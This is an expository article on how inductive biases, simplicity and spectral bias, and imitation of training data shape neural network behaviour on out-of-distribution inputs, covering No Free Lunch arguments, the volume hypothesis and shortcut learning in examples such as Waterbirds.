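# How Inductive Biases and Imitation of Human Data Shape What Trained Models Do on Unfamiliar Inputs

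## Why every learner must guess, and what counts as an unfamiliar input

Machine learning produces a computer program from examples instead of hand-written rules. In most current systems the program is a neural network, a large stack of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI by more than 100 experts, a training algorithm changes these weights when the network makes mistakes, so that it performs better. People then use the trained network, or model, on inputs that were not among the examples. The examples alone do not determine what the model should do with these inputs, but it still gives an answer, which depends on the network's design, the training procedure and the training data.

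### Training by loss minimisation

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output lies from the right answer. Given $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its right answer or label $y_i$, training looks for the function with the lowest average loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(y_i, f(x_i))$$

The average on the right is the training objective. The optimiser is the algorithm that lowers it, usually through a long series of small changes to the weights. A developer wants a low average loss over all the inputs the model will ever meet, which is a slightly different goal. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) call this the ideal objective in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, but nobody can compute it, because nobody has all those inputs.

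The formula also doesn't determine a single solution. A large network can reach the same low average with many different settings of its weights, and those settings can give different outputs on new inputs. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one solution rather than another when both fit the training data equally well.

### The No Free Lunch argument

David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies inferring the unseen from the seen. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved mathematical versions of his worry, known as the "No Free Lunch" theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a person who guesses on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only what happened on the mornings before. There are $2^3 = 8$ possible histories and $2^7 = 128$ possible rules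 for guessing. Each rule is right every morning in exactly one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every morning in the remaining one. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is therefore wrong half the time, even the rule that always expects the opposite of what has happened so far.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version that requires only counting. If each of $n$ inputs can have any of $k$ outputs, and the learner has seen the outputs at $m$ inputs, then $k^{n-m}$ functions fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of these functions give each possible output, so counting them gives no reason to prefer one output over another.

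Their worked example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18 as both inputs and outputs. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. What does 0 go to? Sixteen inputs remain unseen, so $19^{16}$ functions fit, about 288 quintillion, and each of the 19 possible answers at 0 has $19^{15}$ of them behind it. Most people would guess the identity, $f_1(x) = x$, and answer 0. But the cubic

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

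fits just as well, since the added product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11. ("Mod 19" means keeping only the remainder after division by 19.) At 0 the product is $-352$, which leaves a remainder of 9, so the cubic's answer is 9.

Family size alone does not explain why the identity should be preferred to the cubic. Learning theory recommends small families because a good fit within a small family is less likely to be luck, and this setting has only 361 straight lines, against 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the cubic also belongs to a family of 361, made by fixing its two leading terms and letting the other two vary. Although that family looks rigged, the theory gives no formal reason to choose the straight lines over it. Preferring low degree does not work as a general rule either, because it fails badly on the function that rounds each number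 down to the nearest ten, which most people would also call simple.

The averages give every conceivable function equal weight, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nothing motivates this weighting. It amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so learning then fails. They reject the popular claim that all learning algorithms are equally good, but accept that no procedure that works from data alone succeeds everywhere, so each one carries a bias. They add that many standard methods take a family of hypotheses as well as data, and that one can justify such a method relative to the family a person has chosen for the problem. This is a good defence of a statistician with one well-understood problem, but it helps less with a general-purpose system, for which nobody can choose a family problem by problem.

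The usual answer is that real-world functions tend to be simple and neural networks tend to learn simple functions. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that real datasets compress far better than random ones. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute this finding, but ask what "simple" is relative to and why past success should count in favour of simplicity.

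### Why experience cannot supply the first bias

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) restates the old objection that using experience to justify which functions we expect is using induction to defend induction. For example, we might try straight lines again because they worked before. Ebtekar and colleagues derive this objection as a corollary of their count.

Suppose a learner faces a series of problems and even gets to see the complete function behind each one afterward. If we number the possible functions, then the mapping from each problem $i$ to the number of its function is itself a function, so the earlier count applies to it too. Among all the series that fit the past problems, each of the $k^n$ possible functions comes next equally often. Even after a thousand problems in a row where the function was the identity, each of the $19^{19}$ candidates still comes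 next in an equal share of the series that fit.

Evolution has the same problem. In their toy model, each creature computes one fixed function on the 19 numbers and survives each day only if its output equals that day's input. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the starting population contained every function in equal numbers, only one in 19 of the remaining creatures survives the new input on the fourth day. This is no better than chance, because selection on the first three inputs doesn't favor creatures that give the right output on the fourth. They argue that real evolution got further because its starting mix was uneven, with molecules forming simple computing arrangements more often than complicated ones.

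Experience can still sharpen a bias. This happens on a large scale in modern AI, where a network brings biases learned from one body of data to the next. But the network needed an earlier bias to generalize from the first body of data to the second. Testing on held-out examples does not remove the need for such a bias. Wolpert observes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that scientists' trust in these tests must itself correspond to a bias towards some functions over others.

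### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

The counting argument treats all unseen inputs alike, but practitioners distinguish them by whether they come from the same probability distribution as the training data. A probability distribution describes how often each kind of input and label occurs. New inputs from the same distribution are called in-distribution, and a developer can estimate the model's error on them by testing it on examples held out from training. That estimate no longer applies to inputs from a different distribution, which are called out-of-distribution. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses the standard definition of a distribution shift, which is a difference between the distribution behind the training data and the one behind the test data.

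*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) shows how poorly in-distribution error can predict error elsewhere. They trained networks on the sine curve between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. A polynomial of degree nine stays within about 1% of the sine on that interval, but the two diverge outside it. One network received $x$ as its input. Another of identical design received $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, which made its task easy because the answer was among its inputs. Both had an error of 0.3% on the training interval. Between $\pi$ and $3\pi$, the first network's error was 155.9% and the second's was still 0.3%.

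Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on telling two such candidates apart. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical gap between two curves on the training window, $\sigma$ the noise in each measurement and $n$ the number of measurements. For at least one of the two curves, any test on that data identifies it correctly with probability at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

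where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 measurements, a gap of 0.01 and noise of 1, the bound is 0.52, barely better than a coin toss. More or cleaner data loosen it. Unlike No Free Lunch, this result needs no equal weighting of bizarre functions; two smooth and sensible ones are enough.

### Four ways for an input to be unfamiliar

"Out-of-distribution" covers several situations that require different things of a model. Jeon and colleagues define three of them using pictures of coloured shapes, where the task is to name the shape.

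**Changed input frequencies.** Red shapes are rare in training, but in use they are as common as yellow and blue ones. Even if no individual picture is new, the error rate on red shapes now has a third of the weight in the average error, whereas it hardly affected the average in training.

**A broken correlation.** Every square in the training data is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, but in use the colours vary freely. A model that goes by colour alone gets a perfect training score and then fails. Colour here is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if the correlation is the same in all the training data, nothing in that data shows that the cue is unstable. The same thing happens with photographs. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP, an OpenAI model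 that matches images with captions, is significantly less accurate on a test set of animals against unusual backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass.

**Values outside the training range.** An input may have a value that never appeared in training, such as a blue shape when no training shape was blue. With numerical inputs this is extrapolation in the everyday sense, as with the sine curve beyond $\pi$. Ecologists face it when they predict how ecosystems exchange water and carbon with the air. In *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark for such predictions, a classifier could tell test inputs from training inputs more easily when the data were split by temperature than when they were split by period or place.

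**New combinations of familiar parts.** Suppose a model has learned to sort a list and then reverse it, and to reverse a list and then remove duplicates. If it must now sort a list and then remove duplicates, it knows both operations but hasn't seen them paired in that order. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) measures this kind of shift by comparing how often each pair of neighbouring operations occurs in the test data and in training. It uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and infinite if the test data contain a pair that never occurred in training.

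The cases overlap. For a model trained only on red squares and blue hearts, a red heart is a new combination and also breaks the correlation between colour and shape. The cases differ in what they require of the model, which must ignore the colour to name the shape but use both features to describe the picture.

In all four cases the right answer for a given input stays the same. It can also change, as when the same weather readings go with a different exchange of water in a later year. *FLUXtrapolation* treats this as a separate failure and found that larger changes in inputs did not always come with larger changes in the relation between inputs and outputs. For water loss from land, that relation changed markedly across time and temperature, but less from place to place. No model can be ready for every change of this sort, so *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the theory of distribution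 shift as a way to state and test assumptions about the shift, not as a universal remedy.

### Where the bias comes from

One source is the architecture, meaning the network's layout and the form of its input, which makes some functions easy to express and others hard. The sine experiment changed only the form of the input. Aguilar and colleagues got a similar effect with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data. Without changing its weights, they reduced its error outside the window from 226.2% to 0.1% by supplying sines and cosines instead of raw numbers.

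The optimiser also matters because it determines which of the many good solutions training reaches. *Large Learning Rates* reports that larger training steps make models less dependent on misleading cues. The training objective matters too. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that classifiers avoid shortcuts when they learn to model the whole input instead of only the label. The training data also shape what a model does on inputs far from its examples. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) traced CLIP's unusual robustness to distribution shift to its training data, and earlier work had already ruled out the quantity of data as the cause.

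A language model's training data are largely a record of human behaviour, and training happens in stages. In pre-training, the network reads text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss at each step is $-\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$, which is small when the network gave the actual next token a high probability. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text. Developers then apply fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, often demonstrations of the behaviour they want. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training rewards good outcomes. The model then acts as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the purpose of these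 later stages is to make the model an assistant whose behaviour fits a written set of values.

The order and proportions of the training stages vary. The K2 Team, in *K2-Horizon* (2026), report pre-training their largest open model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of carefully selected text. They next applied reinforcement learning to five separate copies of the model and merged them into one. Last, they fine-tuned the merged model on demonstrations, using 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the pre-training volume. Not all of the text was written by humans, since the team generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of pre-training data by machine.

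### Robust and brittle

A model is robust under a distribution shift if it keeps its good performance, and brittle if it loses it. Both terms apply only relative to a particular shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared CLIP models with standard image classifiers and found them more robust to natural changes in the photographs. The same CLIP models were much more vulnerable to a misleading word written into the picture, which cut their performance by 34.74% on average. *CNS-Bench* (2025) later tested other classifiers on images altered in gradual steps. The point at which models failed also depended on the type of alteration, and for some types the ranking of the models changed as the alteration grew stronger.

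Jeon and colleagues supply the main counterevidence. Across more than 100,000 trained models and 26 methods, they found that a method that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, even when it was designed for only one. However, their shifts all altered the mix of ordinary features such as colour, background or the hospital a scan came from, and written words differ from these features. CLIP learned from captions and can read to some extent, which probably explains why a false written label misleads it more than it misleads a classifier that never learned to connect pictures with text.

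## Why neural networks prefer simple functions

Every learner needs a bias, according to the No Free Lunch argument, and a neural network has one before it receives any data. Its architecture can express an enormous range of functions, but random settings of its weights produce some of them far more often than others, and the common ones tend to be simple. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit data with functions that have short descriptions. Researchers disagree about how much of this bias comes from the architecture and how much comes from how training changes the weights.

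### Drawing weights at random

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many different settings give the same function. If we draw all the weights at random many times, the share of draws that give a function $f$ estimates its prior probability $P(f)$, called "prior" because no training has happened yet.

A learner without any bias would give every function the same probability. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis found that neural networks instead roughly obey an upper bound, which Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, take as their starting point:

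$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $K(f)$ is the description length of $f$, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints its full table of answers. The constants $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. If $a$ is 1, each extra bit of description length halves the upper bound on the probability of $f$, so ten extra bits lower the bound about a thousandfold. Because this is only an upper bound, a simple function may still be rare.

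No program can compute $K$ exactly for every function, so researchers use a substitute. Mingard and colleagues write a function's outputs as a string of 0s and 1s, with the inputs in a fixed order, and apply a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which zip files also use. The measure counts the new patterns found while scanning the string, so a string that repeats 01 scores lower than a typical run of coin tosses. It misses some regularities (a short program can print the binary digits of π, but they score like random digits), though other measures of complexity gave similar results.

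To explain why random weights favour short descriptions, Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Gon Buzaglo and others. It shows that functions a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large part of a wide network's weight space. Roughly, such a function fixes only some of the weights and leaves the others free to vary.

### An experiment with seven binary inputs

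Mingard and colleagues tested the idea on Boolean functions, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. With seven inputs there are $2^7 = 128$ input combinations and $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Their network had ten layers with 40 units each, and they drew 100 million sets of weights for it from a bell curve.

Earlier researchers could not change the simplicity bias much, so some other property might have explained the success of neural networks. Mingard and colleagues avoided this problem by using tanh, an S-shaped curve, as the activation function that each unit applies to its summed input. Increasing the spread $\sigma_w$ of the random weights moves a tanh network into a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The simplicity bias then weakens while the architecture stays the same.

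At $\sigma_w = 1$, the probability of a given function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its complexity. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$, so under an ideal measure of complexity, half of all functions have the maximum complexity and another quarter are one bit below it. The two trends cancel, so a function drawn at random from this network was about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

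This balance is delicate. If the probability of each function falls only as $2^{-\alpha K}$, with $\alpha$ below 1, the total probability at complexity $K$ is

$$P(K) \approx 2^{K} \cdot 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, adding 100 bits of complexity multiplies the total probability by $2^{10}$, or about a thousand. The chaotic network, at $\sigma_w = 8$, had this problem. Each of its simplest functions was still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many more complex functions that random draws mostly gave complex ones.

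They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until each network got all 64 right, and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training data. A learner that picked one of these uniformly at random did no better than chance. On simple targets, the network at $\sigma_w = 1$ made far fewer errors than the chaotic one, but the gap shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did poorly on very complex targets. The network at $\sigma_w = 1$ usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic one usually learned one that was too complex.

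In another test, they discarded every function above a chosen complexity ceiling. All the learners did best when the ceiling equalled the target's complexity. As the ceiling rose further, the unbiased learner's error grew linearly, while the error of the network at $\sigma_w = 1$ hardly changed because it rarely arrived at the complex functions that the higher ceiling allowed.

The same pattern appeared with images. Networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) made more errors the deeper they were in the chaotic regime. Scrambling a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, narrowed the difference in errors. In all these experiments, the training and test inputs came from the same pool, so the results help explain why networks generalize at all, but they do not test a distribution shift.

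### Low frequencies first

A second explanation concerns the order in which a network learns. Mathematicians can break a curve down into a sum of low-frequency waves, which vary slowly, and high-frequency waves, which vary rapidly. Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn the low frequencies first.

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The network fitted the lower frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest and so contributed much more to the loss.

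The order in which a network learns frequencies matters when the data contain noise. In another experiment, Rahaman and colleagues added a wave to the labels of digit images. A low-frequency wave damaged performance on held-out images because the network fitted it readily. With a high-frequency wave, the network learned the true labels first, and its error on held-out images fell. The error rose later, as the network began to fit the noise, so stopping training when the error was lowest would give a good model despite the noisy labels.

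One explanation is that a network needs large weights to produce rapid wiggles, and gradient descent, the usual optimiser, can only enlarge weights gradually. Another uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks train. The kernel splits what the network has to learn into patterns, each with a number called an eigenvalue. *Spectral methods* (2026) explains that the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster, and that for some architectures the large eigenvalues belong to low frequencies. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) calculates that the time to learn a frequency $k$ grows as $k^2$, so a frequency of 50 takes about 100 times as long as a frequency of 5.

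The same analysis found an exception. Two-layer networks without the constant offsets that units normally add to their inputs cannot represent odd frequencies, including some very low ones. A particular architecture may therefore be unable to represent a function that is simple by ordinary standards.

Networks do not always learn low frequencies first. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that the bias is actually towards the main directions of variation in the data as the network receives it. In its toy example, changing the input features made the network learn frequencies near a chosen value before the low ones. This fits the experiment by Aguilar and colleagues in which using sines and cosines as inputs made a repeating curve easy to continue.

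Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found spectral bias in modern image classifiers trained on photographs. But the changes that made these networks more accurate on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the frequencies of the learned function overall, while lowering them near the examples of each class. A good classifier apparently needs to be smooth near its examples but can change sharply elsewhere.

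### The volume of good solutions or the path of training

The random-weights account and the learning-order account suggest different causes. According to the first, networks learn simple functions because these fill most of the weight space, so any method that finds a good fit will probably find one of them. According to the second, gradient descent is biased towards solutions that are better than the typical one.

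The first view is known as the volume hypothesis. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022 that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more volume than those that do not. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe the broader idea that, apart from the loss, relative volume mainly determines which networks training produces.

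The direct test is "guess and check". A researcher draws random weights, discards them if the network makes any training error, and repeats until one setting fits. This gives each function that fits the training set $S$ the probability

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. The data rule out the functions that do not fit and leave the relative odds of the others unchanged. If gradient descent produces the same mixture of functions, its path adds nothing.

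In the Boolean experiment, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks reach. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the prior by the estimated chance that such functions fit $m$ random examples. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs has a chance of $(1-\epsilon)^m$, so one that is wrong on a tenth of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. The predictions closely matched the main trends in trained networks for both values of $\sigma_w$. Mingard and colleagues allow that the optimiser may also add useful biases of its own, particularly in large models.

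*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) was less favourable to the volume hypothesis. Networks found by guess and check generalized worse than networks trained by gradient descent, and making the networks wider helped only those trained by gradient descent. But the experiments had to be small, with two classes and at most 32 training examples. A uniformly random function fits 32 binary labels about once in four billion tries, and each further example halves the odds. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used more data and estimated volumes with a technique from molecular physics. They found that typical solutions were often as good as those from gradient descent, or better.

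The amount of data may explain much of the conflict. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied small networks whose weights could only be $+1$ or $-1$. Instead of waiting for a lucky guess, they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The corrections it needs to do this reveal how many weight settings have each combination. For their basic network on handwritten digits, they compared the most common test accuracy among perfect fits with the accuracy from gradient descent:

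| Training images | Typical random solution | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Across three architectures and two datasets, the gap was 21 to 30 points with 30 images and 5 to 14 points with 600. It did not shrink with every increase in training set size, and it never closed. Gradient descent therefore contributed something in every case, although the architecture and the data accounted for more of the result as the training set grew. Nobody knows whether the gap disappears at the scale of modern models, because nobody can count solutions for models that large.

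How well guess and check generalizes also depends on the network's width and depth. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves this for matrix factorization, a simplified network that multiplies several matrices together to recover a hidden one from incomplete measurements. Guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than random weights chosen without looking at the data. But as the network gets deeper, it improves towards perfect recovery, at least when the units are linear and the weights are suitably scaled. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent generalized well throughout.

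The two explanations also overlap. When Rahaman and colleagues made small random changes to a trained network's weights, the high-frequency parts of its function degraded much sooner than the low-frequency parts. This suggests that high-frequency functions need finely tuned weights and so occupy little of the weight space, which would make them rare among random networks as well as slow to learn. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports that spectral bias, the tendency to learn low frequencies first, also appears with quasi-Newton optimisers, which choose their steps differently from plain gradient descent.

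Pakman and colleagues also point out that whether a solution generalizes depends on the true function. Networks have a large volume of simple solutions, which are good when the true function is simple, but no network has a large volume of good solutions in general.

### When the bias is too strong, and when more of it helps

When the function to be learned is not simple, a different activation function might work better than the usual ones. Most modern networks use ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged, or a smooth relative of it. An earlier finding traced the simplicity bias of typical architectures to ReLU. Building on it, Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched by computer for new activation functions in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025). Each candidate was a flexible line through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a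 fresh network with the candidate, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve performance on held-out data.

For image classification, the search found almost nothing better than ReLU. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a curve much like GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. ReLU networks did much worse when they had to give the class of the same images as a number, so that a picture of a seven should produce the output 7. Irregular, jagged activation functions clearly improved performance on this task. Unlike in classification, the more accurate networks also computed more complex functions.

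Tabular data gave a similar result. On 16 real datasets, standard ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, but learned activation functions closed the gap. Teney and colleagues suggest that a small change in a table's inputs, such as moving to the next day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, while similar images usually have the same label.

ReLU cannot be the only source of simplicity bias, because the tanh network at $\sigma_w = 1$ had a prior much like that of a ReLU network. However, Mingard and colleagues could weaken the bias of tanh networks by spreading out the weights, while doing the same with ReLU networks barely changed their bias. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) states that ReLU weakens spectral bias, because its kinks help a network represent functions that are not smooth. These findings probably differ because they compare ReLU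 networks with different alternatives. ReLU is less smooth than a gentle S-shaped activation, but it gives much simpler functions than a jagged learned activation or a tanh network in the chaotic regime.

In *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, Glowacki (2026) did the opposite, adding a constraint to make the learned function simpler. Glowacki trained networks to distinguish jets (sprays of particles from collisions) produced by gluons from jets produced by W bosons. According to relativity, the physics does not depend on how fast the observer is moving, so the training loss for one version of the network included a penalty whenever its output changed for a jet viewed from a different moving frame.

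Both versions were about 94% accurate on familiar jets. The constrained version was simpler in that its loss changed less when its weights moved, and a smaller network could copy its outputs more closely. Glowacki then replaced the W bosons with particles absent from training and measured the probability that the network ranked a random pair of jets correctly, where guessing would score 0.5. With Z bosons, which closely resemble W bosons, the constraint raised this probability from 0.936 to 0.943, a difference within the variation between training runs. With top quarks, which are quite different, the constraint raised it from 0.42 to 0.53.

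That second gain is larger, but it only took the network from worse than guessing to slightly better than guessing. The constraint also built a true fact about physics into the network, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of simplicity from the benefit of that fact. An equally simple but false constraint might well have made performance worse.

### Short programs and the choice of language

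Is there any reason to expect simplicity to work on new problems, beyond its past success? Ebtekar and colleagues argue that good generalization needs a bias towards short programs, and they base this on Solomonoff induction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that combines the predictions of all possible programs and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. Let $L$ be the total log loss on some data $x$, measured in bits, which is the loss used to train language models summed over the whole sequence. The combined predictor $\xi$ then satisfies, for every single predictor $\nu$ with a program of length $\ell$,

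$$L(\xi, x) - L(\nu, x) \le \ell$$

This follows because the mixture always includes $\nu$ with a weight of at least $2^{-\ell}$. A predictor with a 1,000-bit program can therefore beat the mixture by at most 1,000 bits in total, even over a billion observations. No procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever produce more output, so no computer can carry out the full calculation, and Solomonoff induction serves as an ideal to compare real systems with.

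The standard objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language with a one-symbol command for the strange cubic that fits the points 4, 8 and 11, and a long expression for the identity. Any set of preferences counts as a simplicity bias in some language, namely one that gives short codes to whatever those preferences favour. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be large enough to outweigh all the evidence in the data. For sequences up to any given length, one can choose a language that gives Solomonoff's probabilities almost any values. Simon McGregor, Daniel Herrmann, Sven Neth and Tom Sterkenburg have all challenged the view that Solomonoff induction is the gold standard for learning from data.

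Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning, so they measure program length relative to the information a learner already has. *Hamlet* is long, but someone who has a copy can specify it by title alone. Similarly, a short program can use any language, software library or dataset available to the learner. They prove that, up to a fixed constant, a rival can beat this version of Solomonoff induction by no more than the extra information about the data in its code, and that no short program can reliably create such information from nothing.

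This explains what is wrong with the cubic. A learner can easily settle on the identity after seeing only that 4 maps to 4. It would need information equivalent to the unseen points to pick out that cubic before seeing all three.

The reply only partly answers the objection. It implies that no realistic alternative will predict much better, but not that the predictions will be right, and the fixed constant can still matter when data are scarce. Under this reply, the bias also depends on the learner's history. The information available to a pre-trained model includes what it has already learned, so what counts as simple can differ between models trained on different data.

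It is unclear how closely actual networks follow this ideal. Small networks can encode small logical circuits, but a narrow network is not the same as a short program, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias in weight space extends to short programs of every kind. They mention a suggestive 2024 experiment in which Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction using only the output of randomly generated programs. The networks also did well on inputs they had not seen. By the No Free Lunch argument, the training data cannot fully account for this, so part of the bias must have come from the networks themselves.

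## When the simple cue is the wrong one

The bias towards simple functions can lead a network to rely on a simple cue even when the input also contains a more reliable one, which researchers call shortcut learning. Accuracy on held-out data from the same source stays high, so developers may not notice the problem until conditions change.

### Birds classified by their background

The Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, is a standard example. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task was to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appeared in front of an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 images showed a waterbird on land.

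ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, was fine-tuned until it got every training image right. Its accuracy averaged 97.3% on test images weighted to match the proportions in the training data, but was only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A network trained to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few blond people were men, averaged 94.8% accuracy but only 41.1% in its worst group.

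The perfect training score shows that the network did not rely on background alone, which would have misclassified 5% of the training images. But if it had learned what waterbirds look like, it should have done better on new pictures of the rare combinations, so it had probably memorized many of the exceptions instead. After a single pass through the training data, the network was relying almost entirely on background. Its average accuracy was already 93.8%, but its accuracy in the worst group was just 6.7%.

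One remedy changes the training objective. Instead of the average loss over all images, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss in the worst group:

$$\min_f \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathcal{L}(y_i, f(x_i))$$

where $N_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. With ordinary settings this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 76.9%, and did nothing for the hair classifier. A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so the new objective has little left to correct. Stopping the training early, before the network could memorize the exceptions, raised the Waterbirds figure to 86.0%. A later comparison in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) gives 91.4% for the same method.

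However, group DRO requires someone to suspect the shortcut in advance and record which group each training image belongs to. Protection against one shift may also fail under a slightly different one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods then dropped noticeably, in one case by about 34.7%.

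### Several good cues, only one of them used

The background in Waterbirds is easy to learn but predicts the label imperfectly. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied what networks do when a simple feature and many complex ones all predict the label perfectly.

Each example in one of their datasets was a list of 50 numbers. The first number was above 0.1 for one class and below −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separated the classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated across five bands of values, so a classifier needed four thresholds. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough for 100% accuracy.

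After training, they shuffled the values of chosen features among the test examples, which destroyed those features' connection to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features at once did not change accuracy, and the result was the same with 249. The networks could use the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with them when the simple feature was absent.

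The same thing happened with images. Each picture in another dataset had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

To test whether networks ignore complex features only when the simple one is perfect, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature 95% reliable and kept the complex ones, now with seven bands, at 100%. The networks still relied entirely on the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so here too they had apparently memorized many exceptions. They still didn't use the complex features when the researchers combined the predictions of several networks or used adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to cause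 errors.

These datasets have unusually clean divisions between features. Shah and colleagues connect them with failures on real data by hypothesizing that misleading cues are usually simple. This is plausible for water and forest backgrounds, but a misleading cue can also be more complex than the right one.

### The dispute over texture and shape

For several years, the best-known claim about shortcuts in image classifiers was that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, rely on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) took CNNs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on images in which texture and shape disagreed. Given a cat with the skin of an elephant, ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant". People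 more often went by shape. The same architecture learned to rely on shape when trained on a stylized version of ImageNet, so the architecture did not make the preference for texture inevitable.

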